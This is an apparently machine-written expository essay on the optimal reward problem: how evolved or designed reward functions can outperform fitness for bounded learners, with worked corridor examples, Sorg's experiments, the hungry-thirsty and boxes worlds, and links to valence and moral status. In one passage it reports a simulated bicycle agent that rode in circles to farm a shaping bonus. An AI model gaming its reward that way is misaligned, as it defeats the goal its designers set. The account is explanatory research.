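# Evolved reward functions in simulated agents as a model of how valence arises

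## Reward, fitness and valence

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward, a number that scores how things are going at each moment. The learner, which may be a program, a robot or part of an animal's brain, gradually learns to behave in ways that bring more reward. In engineering, a person writes the rule that produces the number, whereas in animals natural selection shaped innate responses such as hunger, pain and the pleasure of sweet food. Since the early 1990s, researchers have built simulations in which individuals learn from a reward during their lives, while a slower search alters the reward according to how well those lives turn out. They have used these simulations to study where motivation comes from and, more speculatively, how valence (the positive or negative character of states such as pleasure and pain) arose. The central question is when selection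 favours an inner reward that differs from reproductive success.

### An animal that learns from reward

A vole lives in a burrow and feeds on berries at the far side of a field. It is always in some *state* (in the burrow, at the hedge, under the bush, hungry or full) and takes some *action* (run, dig, bite). Its *policy* is the rule that pairs states with actions, and learning means changing that rule. After every step the vole receives an *internal reward*, such as 1 for a mouthful of berries, −1 for a thorn in the paw and 0 for everything else. The *reward function* is the rule that turns its situation into these numbers. Barto (2012) explains in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* that a zero adds nothing, and in many tasks nearly every step brings a zero. The vole runs for a long while before it eats, and it has to discover which of those steps helped it get the food.

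What the vole learns to maximise is the *return*, the total of the reward still to come. Usually later rewards count for less, which is called *discounting*:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a mouthful at the next step counts as 1, one a step later as 0.9, and one a step after that as 0.81. The closer γ is to 1, the further a vole will travel past a poor bush to reach a rich one.

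To act on the return the vole needs some estimate of it, and this is the *value function*, a learned guess at the discounted reward that follows from each state. One common way to learn it uses the *reward prediction error*. When the vole moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V is the current guess, and the vole shifts V(s) by some fraction of δ. Suppose that all values start at zero, the fraction is one half, and each trip runs from burrow to hedge to bush and ends with a meal. On the first trip only the meal produces an error (of 1), and the value of the bush rises to 0.5. On the second trip the step from hedge to bush produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, though the vole has not yet eaten anything, and the value of the hedge rises to 0.225. On the third trip a little value reaches the burrow. After many trips the values settle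 at 1 for the bush, 0.9 for the hedge and 0.81 for the burrow, and the vole no longer has to plan a route. It moves to whichever neighbouring state has the highest value.

An animal that cannot foresee where its actions lead can instead learn a value for each action in each state. In the late nineteenth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in a box that opened when they pressed a lever, rewarded them with fish, and found that they pressed it more and more often. Such learning resembles reinforcement learning algorithms in brain activity as well as in behaviour. The book chapter *Frustration due to reward prediction error* describes how neuroscientists have observed quick changes in dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, that follow the reward prediction error.

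Once the hedge has acquired a value, reaching it acts as a reward, even though no berries grow there. Psychologists therefore distinguish *primary reward*, which is innate, from *secondary reward*, which an animal learns because it predicts the primary kind. Money is the obvious human example of a secondary reward, and Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, contrast it with food, temperature and sex, which people want as ends in themselves. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat curiosity and play as innate rather than as habits that an animal learns because they once led to food. They cite a large body of psychological data in which animals explore and play even though those activities have not previously been paired with satisfying a bodily need.

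### Reward and fitness

*Fitness* is an agent's score over its whole life, such as the number of offspring it leaves or, in a simulation, perhaps the number of meals it eats. The vole receives internal reward at every step and can learn from it, but its fitness is final only when it dies.

Sugar is an everyday example of something that can be rewarding without improving fitness. Newborn babies accept sweet tastes and reject bitter ones. *An Evolutionary Perspective on Food and Human Taste* (Breslin, 2013) traces this response to brainstem reflexes that work even in infants born without most of the brain above the brainstem. Simple carbohydrates taste sweet and many toxins taste bitter, so for a fruit-eating ancestor, the innate liking for sweetness was a fairly reliable guide to food that would keep it alive. Cats, which eat only meat, have lost a working gene for the sweet receptor, probably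 because it no longer gave them an advantage, though Breslin notes that this is uncertain. In humans, the liking still helps the roughly one billion people with very low food security identify nutrients, but it contributes to obesity and diabetes among people who always have cheap sweet food within reach.

Experience can reverse the liking for sugar. If an experimenter pairs sugar with nausea, it still tastes sweet but becomes unpleasant. So the inherited reward is a starting point for learning, and it can be a bad one. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* also uses sugar as its example. It argues that evolved rewards drive animals towards what helped their ancestors reproduce, that these rewards did not evolve to make animals happy, and that nobody can decide to switch them off.

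Reward and fitness differ even in the environment where an animal's tastes evolved. An ancestor living among wild fruit trees enjoyed sweetness, but its fitness depended on the offspring it left. For the simulations, this gap is more interesting than the one in the sugar example, which opened because the world changed faster than the genes.

### Two loops, and a critic inside the body

This model has two loops. In the *inner loop*, an individual learns during its life, guided by internal reward. In the *outer loop*, a slower search changes the reward function according to the fitness of the individuals that learned from it. The outer loop in nature is evolution by selection. In a computer, it may be simulated evolution, a test of every candidate reward function, or a calculation of which small change to the reward would raise fitness most. Singh and colleagues formally defined the problem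 of finding the reward function that yields the highest expected fitness.

Barto points out a parallel between the loops. A stimulus becomes a secondary reward because it has predicted primary reward in one animal's experience, and an event becomes a primary reward because it has predicted reproductive success over many generations. But the two loops pick up different regularities. If food has always grown in places with certain features, selection can make those features attractive from birth. It cannot do the same for a particular bush, which will be gone in a few generations, so the vole must learn where the bush is. Singh and colleagues hypothesize that the best reward function captures what is constant across environments, while the value function captures what is peculiar to the animal's own.

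This account depends on rewards arising inside the animal. The textbook diagram of reinforcement learning instead separates the agent from its environment and places a "critic" in the environment to score the agent's behaviour. Singh and colleagues call this view "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the theory to animals. A berry gives off light and scent, but the reward signal arises in the vole's nervous system, for example in its dopamine system, when the vole tastes the berry while hungry.

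Their remedy is to move the boundary between agent and environment. They divide the environment into an external part, the field and the bush, and an internal part, the body and most of the brain, and they place the critic in the internal part. The "agent" is then only the component that learns, and its actions may include internal ones such as releasing a hormone. Praise, a drink of water when thirsty, and recalling a memory can all trigger reward signals, which always come from inside the organism. The learning component cannot directly set its own rewards, because the critic lies outside it. Selection can act on the critic because it is part of the body, so animals can inherit it and differ in it.

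This move explains where reward is located but not how it arose. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that some theories derive reward from the body's set points, such as a proper temperature, and then leave the set points for evolution to explain. It argues that a formal account of an animal's goals requires a formal account of the evolutionary process that produced them. Simulations with an outer loop are attempts at a small part of that account.

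### Functional and felt valence

Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is. Pains, moods, hunger, nausea, boredom and the enjoyment of a joke all have it, though they have little else in common. The word has two easily confused senses. *Felt valence* is the pleasantness or unpleasantness that a conscious being experiences. *Functional valence* is the role that such states play in behaviour and learning, whether or not anything feels them. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a study of the evidence for valence in language models, describes this role. A valenced state is a passing condition, such as the pain of a stubbed toe, which begins sharply and then subsides, rather than a stored belief. It is good or bad to some degree. Conditions in the body or the world trigger it fairly regularly, without anyone having to ask about it. It motivates its owner to seek more or less of something,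 and this motivation strengthens as the state becomes more intense.

An internal reward has some of these marks by construction. It is momentary, it can be positive or negative, it comes in degrees, and it affects what the agent does next. Williams calls the conditions on internal states and their triggers "thin", because preferences and judgements of value can meet them too. Williams also warns that nobody has settled which parts of valence's role in humans are essential to it and which are particular to humans. Other definitions are much more permissive. *The Computational Primitives of Adaptation* (Page, 2026), which presents its theory as a working hypothesis, defines valence as the assignment of approach or avoidance weights to whatever a system encounters. An amoeba that moves up a nutrient gradient has valence in that sense, though it may have nothing like a learned value function.

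Barto notes that the standard formulation of reinforcement learning does not mention pleasantness or unpleasantness and does not need to, since an agent can maximise a number without either. The economists Robson and Robalino (2025) draw a similar distinction in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* between "substantive" utility, which is neural activity that drives choice, and "hedonic" utility, which is pleasure. They defend substantive utility and treat hedonic utility as more tentative.

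The evolutionary hypothesis about valence says that animals have good and bad states because such states guide learning, and that natural selection determined which events produce them. Singh and colleagues apply a version of it to curiosity, writing that evolution probably gave exploration, play and discovery "positive hedonic valence" because these behaviours had contributed to reproductive success. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) extends the idea to all good and bad experience and describes valence as the brain's currency of value. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) covers a related theory that pain is the internal reinforcement signal the brain uses for learning.

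The hypothesis combines three claims. The first is that animals learn from an innate evaluation, and conditioning experiments and the dopamine findings support this well. The second is that selection shaped the evaluation, which is hard to doubt in a case like taste. The third is that animals feel the evaluation as pleasure or pain. Simulations cannot establish the third claim, because they include the evaluation but do not show whether anything feels it.

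Researchers also disagree about the functional part. According to the 2014 essay, the size of an animal's reward for an event should approximate the event's value for fitness. Singh and colleagues concluded from their simulations that the best reward function need not be directly related to fitness. If they are right, the strength of a pleasure may be a poor measure of how much its source contributes to survival.

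Valence matters outside biology because many philosophers ground moral status in it. On a widely held view, a being has interests that others must take into account if it is sentient, meaning that it can have conscious experiences that are good or bad for it. Williams argues that functional valence is not enough for sentience, because something must also experience the states, but on this view a being without functional valence could not be sentient. Some philosophers accept other grounds of moral status besides sentience, so on their view a creature with no valence might still have moral status.

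### Two questions about the reward channel

If an animal learns from an internal reward, we can ask why that reward comes from sweetness, warmth and play, and in what proportions. The simplest reward would be for offspring alone, with food and sex valued only as means to them. Robson and Robalino use a small example to explain why selection might not favour this. Option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has these probabilities reversed. An animal that cares only about offspring and has no inherited preference tries each option once and commits to the one with the better result, choosing at random after a tie. It picks the worse option one time in three. An animal born with a taste for A always picks the better option, and averages 5/3 offspring against about 1.56 for the animal that experiments. The inherited taste does better because it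 reflects the results of many ancestral lives, while a single life includes too few births to learn from.

But the example doesn't require learning, since an animal that always chose A by reflex would do exactly as well as one with a taste for A. It therefore doesn't explain why a reward channel exists when selection could have built the right behaviour directly. Robson and Robalino's explanation is that animals face novel circumstances. Selection can fix a response to circumstances that recur for many generations, but the location of this year's berries is too transient for that, and only the individual can observe it. An inherited reward lets the individual use such local knowledge to pursue ends that were selected over its ancestors' histories. Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, had made a similar argument about choices among gambles with unknown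 odds, where individuals with a suitable utility function can adapt rapidly to whatever the odds turn out to be.

Rayo and Robson consider the cases between two extremes. If individuals were born with all the relevant knowledge that selection has accumulated, a desire for fitness alone would serve them perfectly. If their desires could depend in full detail on every local circumstance, they would amount to automatons, each wired to want only the best action. Real animals seem to lie in between. They don't know much of what their ancestors' survival depended on, and their desires are rather coarse.

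Evidence about which rewards evolve is easily mistaken for evidence that reward-driven learning itself would evolve. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that because nature defines no reward function for organisms, evolution must have produced some kind of intrinsic preference. This follows only for organisms that already learn from reward. Many of the simulations have the same limit. When a researcher gives every agent a reward-driven learning rule and lets the outer loop vary only the rewards, the results can show which rewards selection favors, but not that selection would have produced a reward-driven learner, because the population contained no other kind of agent.

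## The optimal reward problem

In 2009, Singh and colleagues asked whether an animal could reach higher fitness by learning from a reward other than fitness. A year later, Singh, Lewis and colleagues fully defined the problem in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*.

### The definition

The problem involves five things:

- A is the agent. Everything about it is fixed except its reward function: how it learns, what it perceives and remembers, how often it tries something at random.
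- R is the set of reward functions that A could have. A reward can depend only on things that A's body registers, though these may include its past as well as its present situation.
- P is a probability distribution over environments, such as fields with berry bushes in different places.
- h is the history of one life, meaning every observation and action from the first step to the last.
- F(h) is the fitness of that life, a single number.

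The optimal reward function r* is then

r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all r in R,

where chance draws the environment from P, and h is what happens when A spends its life there learning from r. The expression "arg max" means the r that makes the quantity after it as large as possible, and E stands for the average over environments and over luck within a life. To score one candidate reward, a researcher draws an environment, places a newborn agent in it, lets the agent live out its life, records the fitness, and repeats this until the average is reliable.

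Singh and colleagues require R to include the fitness-based reward, r_F, which sums over a whole life to the fitness of that life. If fitness is the number of children, r_F is 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times. The optimal reward does at least as well as r_F because r_F is one of the candidates. This is true by definition and implies nothing about animals. The interesting cases are those in which another reward does strictly better.

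### Why an unlimited agent gains nothing

If an agent always finds the behaviour with the highest expected total of whatever reward it has, no other reward could improve on r_F. The total of r_F is fitness, so an agent with that reward maximises expected fitness.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, develops this point in a doctoral thesis about the design of artificial agents, where the designer's objective takes the place of fitness. A *bounded* agent is one whose limits keep it from the best behaviour. Sorg compares bounded and unbounded agents, each with the fitness-based reward and with the best reward, and their expected fitness falls in this order:

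bounded with r_F ≤ bounded with r* ≤ unbounded with r_F = unbounded with r*

A better reward can therefore recover, at most, the fitness that the agent's limits cost it.

"Unbounded" is a very strong condition. An unbounded agent in an unfamiliar field would include in its plans everything it might learn from each possible action, so it would explore exactly as much as was worthwhile, with no need for curiosity. This calculation is intractable in general. Sorg derives an approximation that takes less computation and adds a reward bonus that grows with the agent's uncertainty about what an action will do. This bonus, a form of curiosity, makes up for much of the approximation's error. If it is suitably scaled, the agent provably explores efficiently.

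The argument also assumes that some available reward expresses fitness. If rewards can depend on the whole history, the body could deliver a single reward equal to F at the moment of death. Maximising that reward would maximise fitness, but it would arrive too late for the agent to learn from it. Rewards that depend only on the current situation and action, however, cannot express some tasks. Abel, Dabney and colleagues, in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the example of an agent on a grid that knows only its position and must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. No reward of this kind ranks the four ways of doing so above all other behaviour.

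It is less clear why a bounded agent would benefit from a reward other than fitness. Sorg concedes that an agent that is bad at maximising fitness will generally be bad at maximising any other reward too.

### Food at the end of a corridor

A small example shows how the gain arises. A corridor has six cells, numbered 0 to 5, with food in cell 5. The agent starts in cell 0 and moves one cell left or right at each step (a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is). When it reaches cell 5, it eats, gains 1 unit of fitness and returns to cell 0. It has a correct map of the corridor. Before each step, it adds up the reward along every possible two-step route and takes the first step of the best one, choosing at random when routes tie. It discounts later reward very slightly, so it never delays eating.

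Suppose first that the agent receives reward only for eating. From cell 3 the food is two steps away, and the agent walks straight to it. From cells 0, 1 and 2 every two-step route earns zero reward, so it wanders. Half of its steps from cell 0 take it to cell 1, so it needs 2 steps on average to get there. Let x be the average number of steps from cell 1 to cell 2. The agent takes one step, and half the time it steps back and needs an average of 2 steps to return to cell 1 and then x more. So x = 1 + ½(2 + x), and x = 4. The same reasoning gives 6 steps from cell 2 to cell 3. The agent therefore averages 12 steps to reach cell 3 and takes 2 more to reach the food, for a total of 14 steps a meal, or about 7 meals in 100 steps.

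If the agent also gets a reward of 0.1 for each step towards the food, two steps to the right from cell 0 earn 0.2, more than any other route, so it sets off at once and keeps going. It eats every 5 steps, or 20 times in 100 steps. It still looks only two steps ahead, but the rewards within those two steps now distinguish a good route from a bad one.

An agent that plans five steps ahead can find the food from cell 0 and gets its 20 meals without the bonus. The same calculation applies to the other planning depths.

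| Steps planned ahead | Steps per meal, reward for eating only | Meals in 100 steps, reward for eating only | Meals in 100 steps, with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 21 | 4.8 | 20 |
| 2 | 14 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 9 | 11.1 | 20 |
| 4 | 6 | 16.7 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

The bonus helps only at depths between 0 and 5. At depth 0 the agent acts at random, so no reward can help it, and at depth 5 it has nothing left to gain.

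Planning further ahead would also have solved the problem, but it requires comparing more routes. With two possible moves at each step, an agent that plans two steps ahead compares 4 routes, and one that plans five steps ahead compares 32. In an open field with four possible moves, the numbers are 16 and 1,024. Whether selection would produce the bonus or the foresight depends on how demanding each is, and the definition doesn't cover this choice because it holds the agent fixed while the reward varies. Sorg defines a joint problem in which agent and reward vary together but does not solve it in the experiments.

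### What a reward can make up for

The corridor agent has only one limitation. Sorg simulated agents with several different limitations, and for each agent searched a small family of reward functions for one that served it well.

Three of the experiments concern *short planning* and *poor representation* of the world. In the first, a bird hunts worms on a grid of nine cells, which walls divide into three dead-end corridors. There is always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The bird can see the worm but may be up to eight steps away from it. Sorg's reward functions combine a reward for eating with a reward for novelty, 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this situation. Repeating an action from the previous step earns 0, and repeating one from ten steps ago earns 0.9. The best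 mixture beat the reward for eating alone at intermediate planning depths, and in some cases it helped as much as planning at least two steps further ahead. At depth 0 and from depth 8 upwards it made no difference, as in the corridor. The novelty reward helps because a bird that avoids repeating itself covers the ground faster than one that moves at random, even though the reward contains no information about where the worm is.

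In the second experiment, the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked, but it saw the worm only when standing on it and planned without accounting for where it had already looked. When it was rewarded only for eating, it averaged fewer than two worms in 200,000 steps. Its model led it to expect food in a place it had just found empty, so it kept going back. A bird that moved at random ate about 1,200. With the best mixture of rewards for eating and novelty, the bird ate about 14,900, compared with about 23,000 for one that kept track of which corridors it had checked. The best mixture weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating, though only eating counted towards fitness.

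The novelty reward requires a record of when the bird last took each action, which the first bird did not have. The critic, the part of the body that issues rewards, uses this record, but the planner never uses it directly.

In the third experiment, the agent has a faulty model of its world. The middle of the world is a dark room of two cells that the agent cannot tell apart, and it repeatedly enters and leaves on the same side, expecting to come out on the other. Sorg added a penalty for places where the agent's predictions keep failing, a motive he likens to anxiety. The agent then took the longer way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step instead of 0.0138. The best possible agent that stays out of the room eats 0.0903. The penalty would paralyse a new agent, whose predictions fail everywhere, so the reward also included a small bonus for actions the agent had seldom tried.

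*Limited learning time* produces the strangest rewards. In Sorg's fish-or-bait world, an agent can eat worms in one corner of a grid for 0.04 units of fitness each. It can also carry a worm uneaten to another corner and exchange it for a fish worth 1 unit. The agent learns the value of each action from scratch by trial and error. Sorg varied its lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and looked for the best reward function at each length.

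The agent needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish. In lives shorter than that, the best reward function gives a small reward for worms and none for fish. In lives of 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time left to benefit. Here the best reward function gives a high reward for worms and penalizes eating fish, even though fish are worth 25 times as much. From 26,000 steps onwards, it gives a high reward for fish and penalizes eating worms, which keeps the agent from eating its bait. An agent whose rewards match the true values (Sorg allowed a constant added to all of them) should not take up fishing until lives reach about 40,000 steps. In lives longer than that, it still finishes about 450 units behind the agent with the best reward function.

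Only the length of life changes, while the world, the food and the fitness value of each meal stay the same. Yet an agent that lives 20,000 steps should dislike the food that an agent living 30,000 steps should like. If evolved rewards work this way, one cannot infer an animal's likes and dislikes solely from what is good for it, even in the environment where they evolved.

### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

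Engineers were adding rewards for intermediate steps, a practice they call *reward shaping*, long before anyone defined the optimal reward problem. These added rewards can encourage unintended behavior. Sorg describes an agent from the 1990s that was learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and received a small bonus for moving toward it. Because there was no penalty for moving away, the agent rode in circles and collected the bonus on every lap.

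In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues found the general remedy, *potential-based* shaping. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds to the reward for a move from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. If the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_H, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᴴΦ(s_H) − Φ(s₀).

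Each intermediate potential appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. Over a long life γᴴ shrinks towards zero, leaving −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent began. All policies gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy is still the best, and an agent earns nothing extra by returning to where it started.

The 0.1 bonus in the corridor is not potential-based, because it subtracts nothing for steps back. This does no harm, since moving back and forth earns 0.1 every two steps while eating earns 1.5 every five. A potential-based version would set the potential of cell k at 0.1k. If we ignore the discount, each step forward then adds 0.1, each step back subtracts 0.1, and the return from cell 5 to cell 0 subtracts 0.5, so a full circuit totals exactly 1, the fitness of one meal. With this version, the two-step planner still heads for the food from every cell and eats 20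 times in 100 steps.

So the corridor does not show that an agent needs a reward with separate goals. Sorg proves that when an agent's only limitation is how far ahead it plans, a well-chosen potential corrects the error completely, so no other reward can do better. Sorg also cites a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora that, for a large class of agents that learn values, potential-based shaping produces the same behaviour as starting the agent with different values. In such agents, selection could act on the inherited starting values, which experience would later overwrite, without changing the reward.

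Other limitations require more than potential-based shaping. A potential affects an agent's estimate of a route only through the two ends, whereas a general reward can favour one route over another between the same two places. Sorg used small mazes with pits to test planners that judge each action from a few sampled outcomes, which introduces errors all along the route. Unrestricted rewards did better than shaping rewards at each planning depth. The bird that cannot see the worm is a clearer case. Singh and colleagues point out that the policy this bird would calculate to be best for eating is one that gets stuck. Shaping preserves that policy, so it cannot produce the persistent searching the bird needs.

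They also argue from psychology that a shaping reward's effect fades as the learner gains experience, but an animal's interest in exploring is as persistent as its hunger. If so, curiosity is a reward in its own right, not just an aid to early learning.

### The economists' version

Economists came to a similar view by asking why people want anything other than descendants. Robson's model of choices among gambles with unknown odds comes closest to a pure desire for fitness. The utility function that lets individuals adapt in this model comes from the rate at which they can expect to produce offspring. A simple rule of thumb that uses this function, with no beliefs about probabilities, leads to the evolutionary optimum. Robson also shows that any rule that reaches the optimum whatever the odds must implicitly contain the same utility function, meaning that an observer could recover it from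 the individual's choices.

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain why human desires look so unlike this. They begin with features of utility that seem irrational, especially that it often depends on conspicuous alternatives a person did not choose. Their central claim, quoted by Singh and colleagues, is that if an agent fully understood the causal and statistical structure of the world, a desire for as many descendants as possible would do strictly better than one that also put weight on intermediate actions such as eating and sex. Without that understanding, it is useful for selection to attach utility to the intermediate actions.

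Sorg gives the example of snakes. Many people still fear a snake after being told it is harmless. People are bad at telling snakes apart, and someone who tests a guess about a snake may die if the guess is wrong, so fearing all snakes compensates for poor discrimination. The fear is a mistake only when the person really knows the snake is harmless. A reward that compensates for a limitation will mislead in this way whenever the limitation is absent.

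Sorg presents the thesis as the computational counterpart of this idea, but Samuelson and Swinkels are concerned with missing information. The agent in the corridor has a perfect map and knows that food leads to fitness, yet it still benefits from an extra reward because it cannot plan far enough ahead. Selection could therefore favor rewards for intermediate steps even in a well-informed animal, if its foresight were short.

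Vromen (2003), in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, objected that Robson's evolutionary scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary work, and that these ideas lead to a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

### What the reward holds and what the animal learns

The economists' division between ancestral and individual knowledge matches Singh and colleagues' hypothesis that rewards capture what is constant across environments and learned values capture what varies. Rayo and Robson argue that this division allows an individual to reach the optimal choice.

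Part of the hypothesis follows logically. The environment is drawn at random after the reward is fixed, so the reward cannot encode which environment was drawn. If the food lay at the left end of the corridor in half of all lives, a reward for each step to the right would lead half the agents away from it. A reward for eating would suit all of them, and each could learn which way to go.

Singh and colleagues expect optimal rewards to reflect regularities in the agent as well as in the world, including the agent's characteristic weaknesses, because its body and brain are the same in every environment it might be born into. This would explain why the rewards in Sorg's experiments so often concern the agent's own condition, such as what it has done lately or where its predictions fail. Such rewards should also carry over to new environments, and Sorg tested this in one case. He gave the reward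 he had found for the dark room to an agent in a different world, where a fan blows the agent away from the worm and, as in the dark room, the agent's model fails to predict what happens. The agent ate 0.0782 worms per step, against 0.0806 with a reward found for that world and 0.0335 with a reward for eating alone. Sorg had designed the second world to expose a similar weakness, and he calls the result a small and preliminary illustration.

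Before concluding that selection favored the features a reward depends on, one should also check which other features it could have depended on. In the 2009 hungry-thirsty world, for instance, rewards could depend on hunger and thirst but not on location, so the search could not have found a reward for being in a particular place.

### Optimal for one learner

The optimal reward depends on the agent, its environments and the measure of fitness. The bonus that nearly triples the two-step planner's meals does nothing for the five-step planner. In the fish-or-bait world, agents that acted at random more often found fishing harder to learn, and their lifetimes had to be longer before the best reward stopped favouring worms. The optimal reward can also depend on other agents. A project report reproduced on Grantome describes pairs of agents with automatically learned rewards, which acquired different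 rewards when it was useful to specialise and the same reward when similar skills were better. What an animal ought to enjoy therefore depends on how it learns, how long it lives and, sometimes, what its neighbours enjoy.

There may also be many optimal rewards. In the corridor, a bonus of 0.001 or 0.5 produces the same 20 meals as a bonus of 0.1, and so does the potential-based version. Selection on meals alone would not favor any of these rewards over the others, so which one an animal had would be an accident of its ancestry. This is evidence against the idea that the size of a reward should approximate the fitness value of the event that triggers it. The size may matter more for a real learner. In the hungry-thirsty world, only a narrow range of penalties for thirst worked well, because too large a penalty distracted the agent from eating.

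Finally, nothing guarantees that evolution finds an optimal reward. The definition specifies which rewards are optimal but not how to search for them. Natural selection works with the variants that arise, and it may settle on a reward that no small change would improve, even if a very different one would do better. The distribution of environments can also change faster than selection adapts the reward, as happened with the human liking for sugar. Singh and colleagues do not claim to have found global optima even in their own simulations. Their argument needs only rewards that give an advantage over others, and they write that what matters is the process of improvement rather than its final result.

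## Searching through rewards in small simulated worlds

The most direct way to find a good reward function is to list many candidates, let simulated agents learn from each, and compare the agents' fitness. Singh and colleagues did this in 2009 in two small worlds, and later researchers reused both worlds.

### Food, water and thirst

The hungry-thirsty world is a 6-by-6 grid, divided by walls into four rooms with gaps between them. One corner always has food and another always has water. At the start of each life, the two corners are chosen at random from 12 possible arrangements, and they stay the same until the agent dies. At each step the agent can eat, drink or try to move in one of four directions.

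When the agent eats, it stops being hungry for one step and gains 1 unit of fitness. Drinking adds no fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts about ten steps and the agent has to keep leaving the food to drink.

The agent learns by *Q-learning*, which works like the vole's value function but keeps a separate estimate Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After each step it shifts this estimate part of the way towards

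r + γ max Q(s′, b),

where b is the best action in the next state s′. The state here consists of the agent's position, hunger and thirst, so there are 144 states and, with six actions, 864 estimates to learn. All of them start very close to zero. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally acts at random. It lives for 75,000 steps.

The reward could depend only on hunger and thirst, so a reward function in this world is a set of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such sets. They tried each set with several learning rates and several rates of random action, and credited it with its best average fitness. The winner was:

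| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Many of the candidates, including this one, beat the best fitness-based reward throughout the agent's life. A fitness-based reward in this world has only two values, one for when the agent is not hungry and another for when it is. The most obvious choice, 1 for not hungry and 0 for hungry, did very badly.

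Singh and colleagues think the zero reward caused the problem. If fruitless actions earn zero, the agent's estimates of their value stay near their starting point, and it has little reason to try anything else. If every hungry step earns a small negative reward, each action the agent tries soon looks worse than those it has not tried, so it tries the others. The small negative numbers in the table therefore make the agent explore, but only because its estimates start at zero.

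This trick also works with a fitness-based reward, so the winner's further advantage must come from how it treats thirst. A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step when it is thirsty than when it is not. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based reward had a penalty of this kind. The penalty helps because drinking then raises the agent's reward immediately. With a fitness-based reward, the agent has to learn the whole route to the food before drinking seems worthwhile, which is slow because the food may be far from the water and Q-learning passes value back only one step at a time.

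Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 per step of thirst and fell quickly on either side. To see why a large penalty does harm, take an invented example in which a round trip between water and food brings three meals worth 0.5 each and leaves the agent thirsty for 8 steps. An agent that stays at the water is almost never thirsty, but it never eats. With a penalty of 0.04, the agent gains 1.5 from food and loses 0.32 to thirst, so the trip is worthwhile. With a penalty of 0.2, it loses 1.6 to thirst and does better by staying at the water. In the simulations, some reward functions kept the agent free of thirst far more of the time than the winning one did, but the agent ate too rarely to reach high fitness.

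In the lower row of the table, the agent's reward after a meal is 1.0 if it is thirsty and 0.5 if it is not, but this doesn't show that the agent likes thirst. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, so it is thirsty just after a meal only if it became thirsty by chance during that step. It can't influence which of the two rewards it gets, and only their average affects what it learns.

Within each life, the agent learned where the food and water were and went back and forth between them. After finding this route, it strayed only through random moves, and its policy remained mostly random in the rooms it seldom visited. The reward function encoded the fact that water matters, which was true in every environment, while the agent's learned estimates encoded how to reach it.

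### Boxes that hold food

The second world has the same grid, but two corners contain boxes. A closed box holds food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat. The box is then fully open and the food escapes. An open box closes again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal adds 1 to fitness, and opening a box adds nothing.

Singh and colleagues, who reported this experiment in more detail in 2010, let the reward depend on the agent's hunger and the state of both boxes, and tested 54,000 reward functions. They ran the search twice. In the *constant* condition, agents lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the *step* condition, they lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half of life, so no agent could gain any fitness until it was middle-aged. The best reward functions were:

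| State of agent and boxes | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fed, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

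In both conditions, a hungry agent gets its highest reward when a box is half-open. In the constant condition, this reward is positive. In the step condition, the agent receives a smaller penalty than usual, which also makes opening boxes worthwhile.

The difference in behaviour is clearest in the step condition. With the best fitness-based reward, every step of the first half of life earns the same −0.01, so the agent has no reason to prefer boxes to bare floor. When food appears, it has to discover that opening boxes leads to meals, and its rate of eating climbs slowly. An agent with the best reward has spent the first 10,000 steps opening empty boxes. It already knows where they are and how to move between them, so it eats at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appears.

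Singh and colleagues compare the first half of these lives to childhood play, which has no immediate use but prepares an animal for later. They add that a temporary bonus for handling boxes would work only if it lasted until the food came, or the agent would lose the habit just before it became useful.

Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage playing with them. The result therefore does not show that play would arise from a search without that option. Some reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open more often than the winning function did, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

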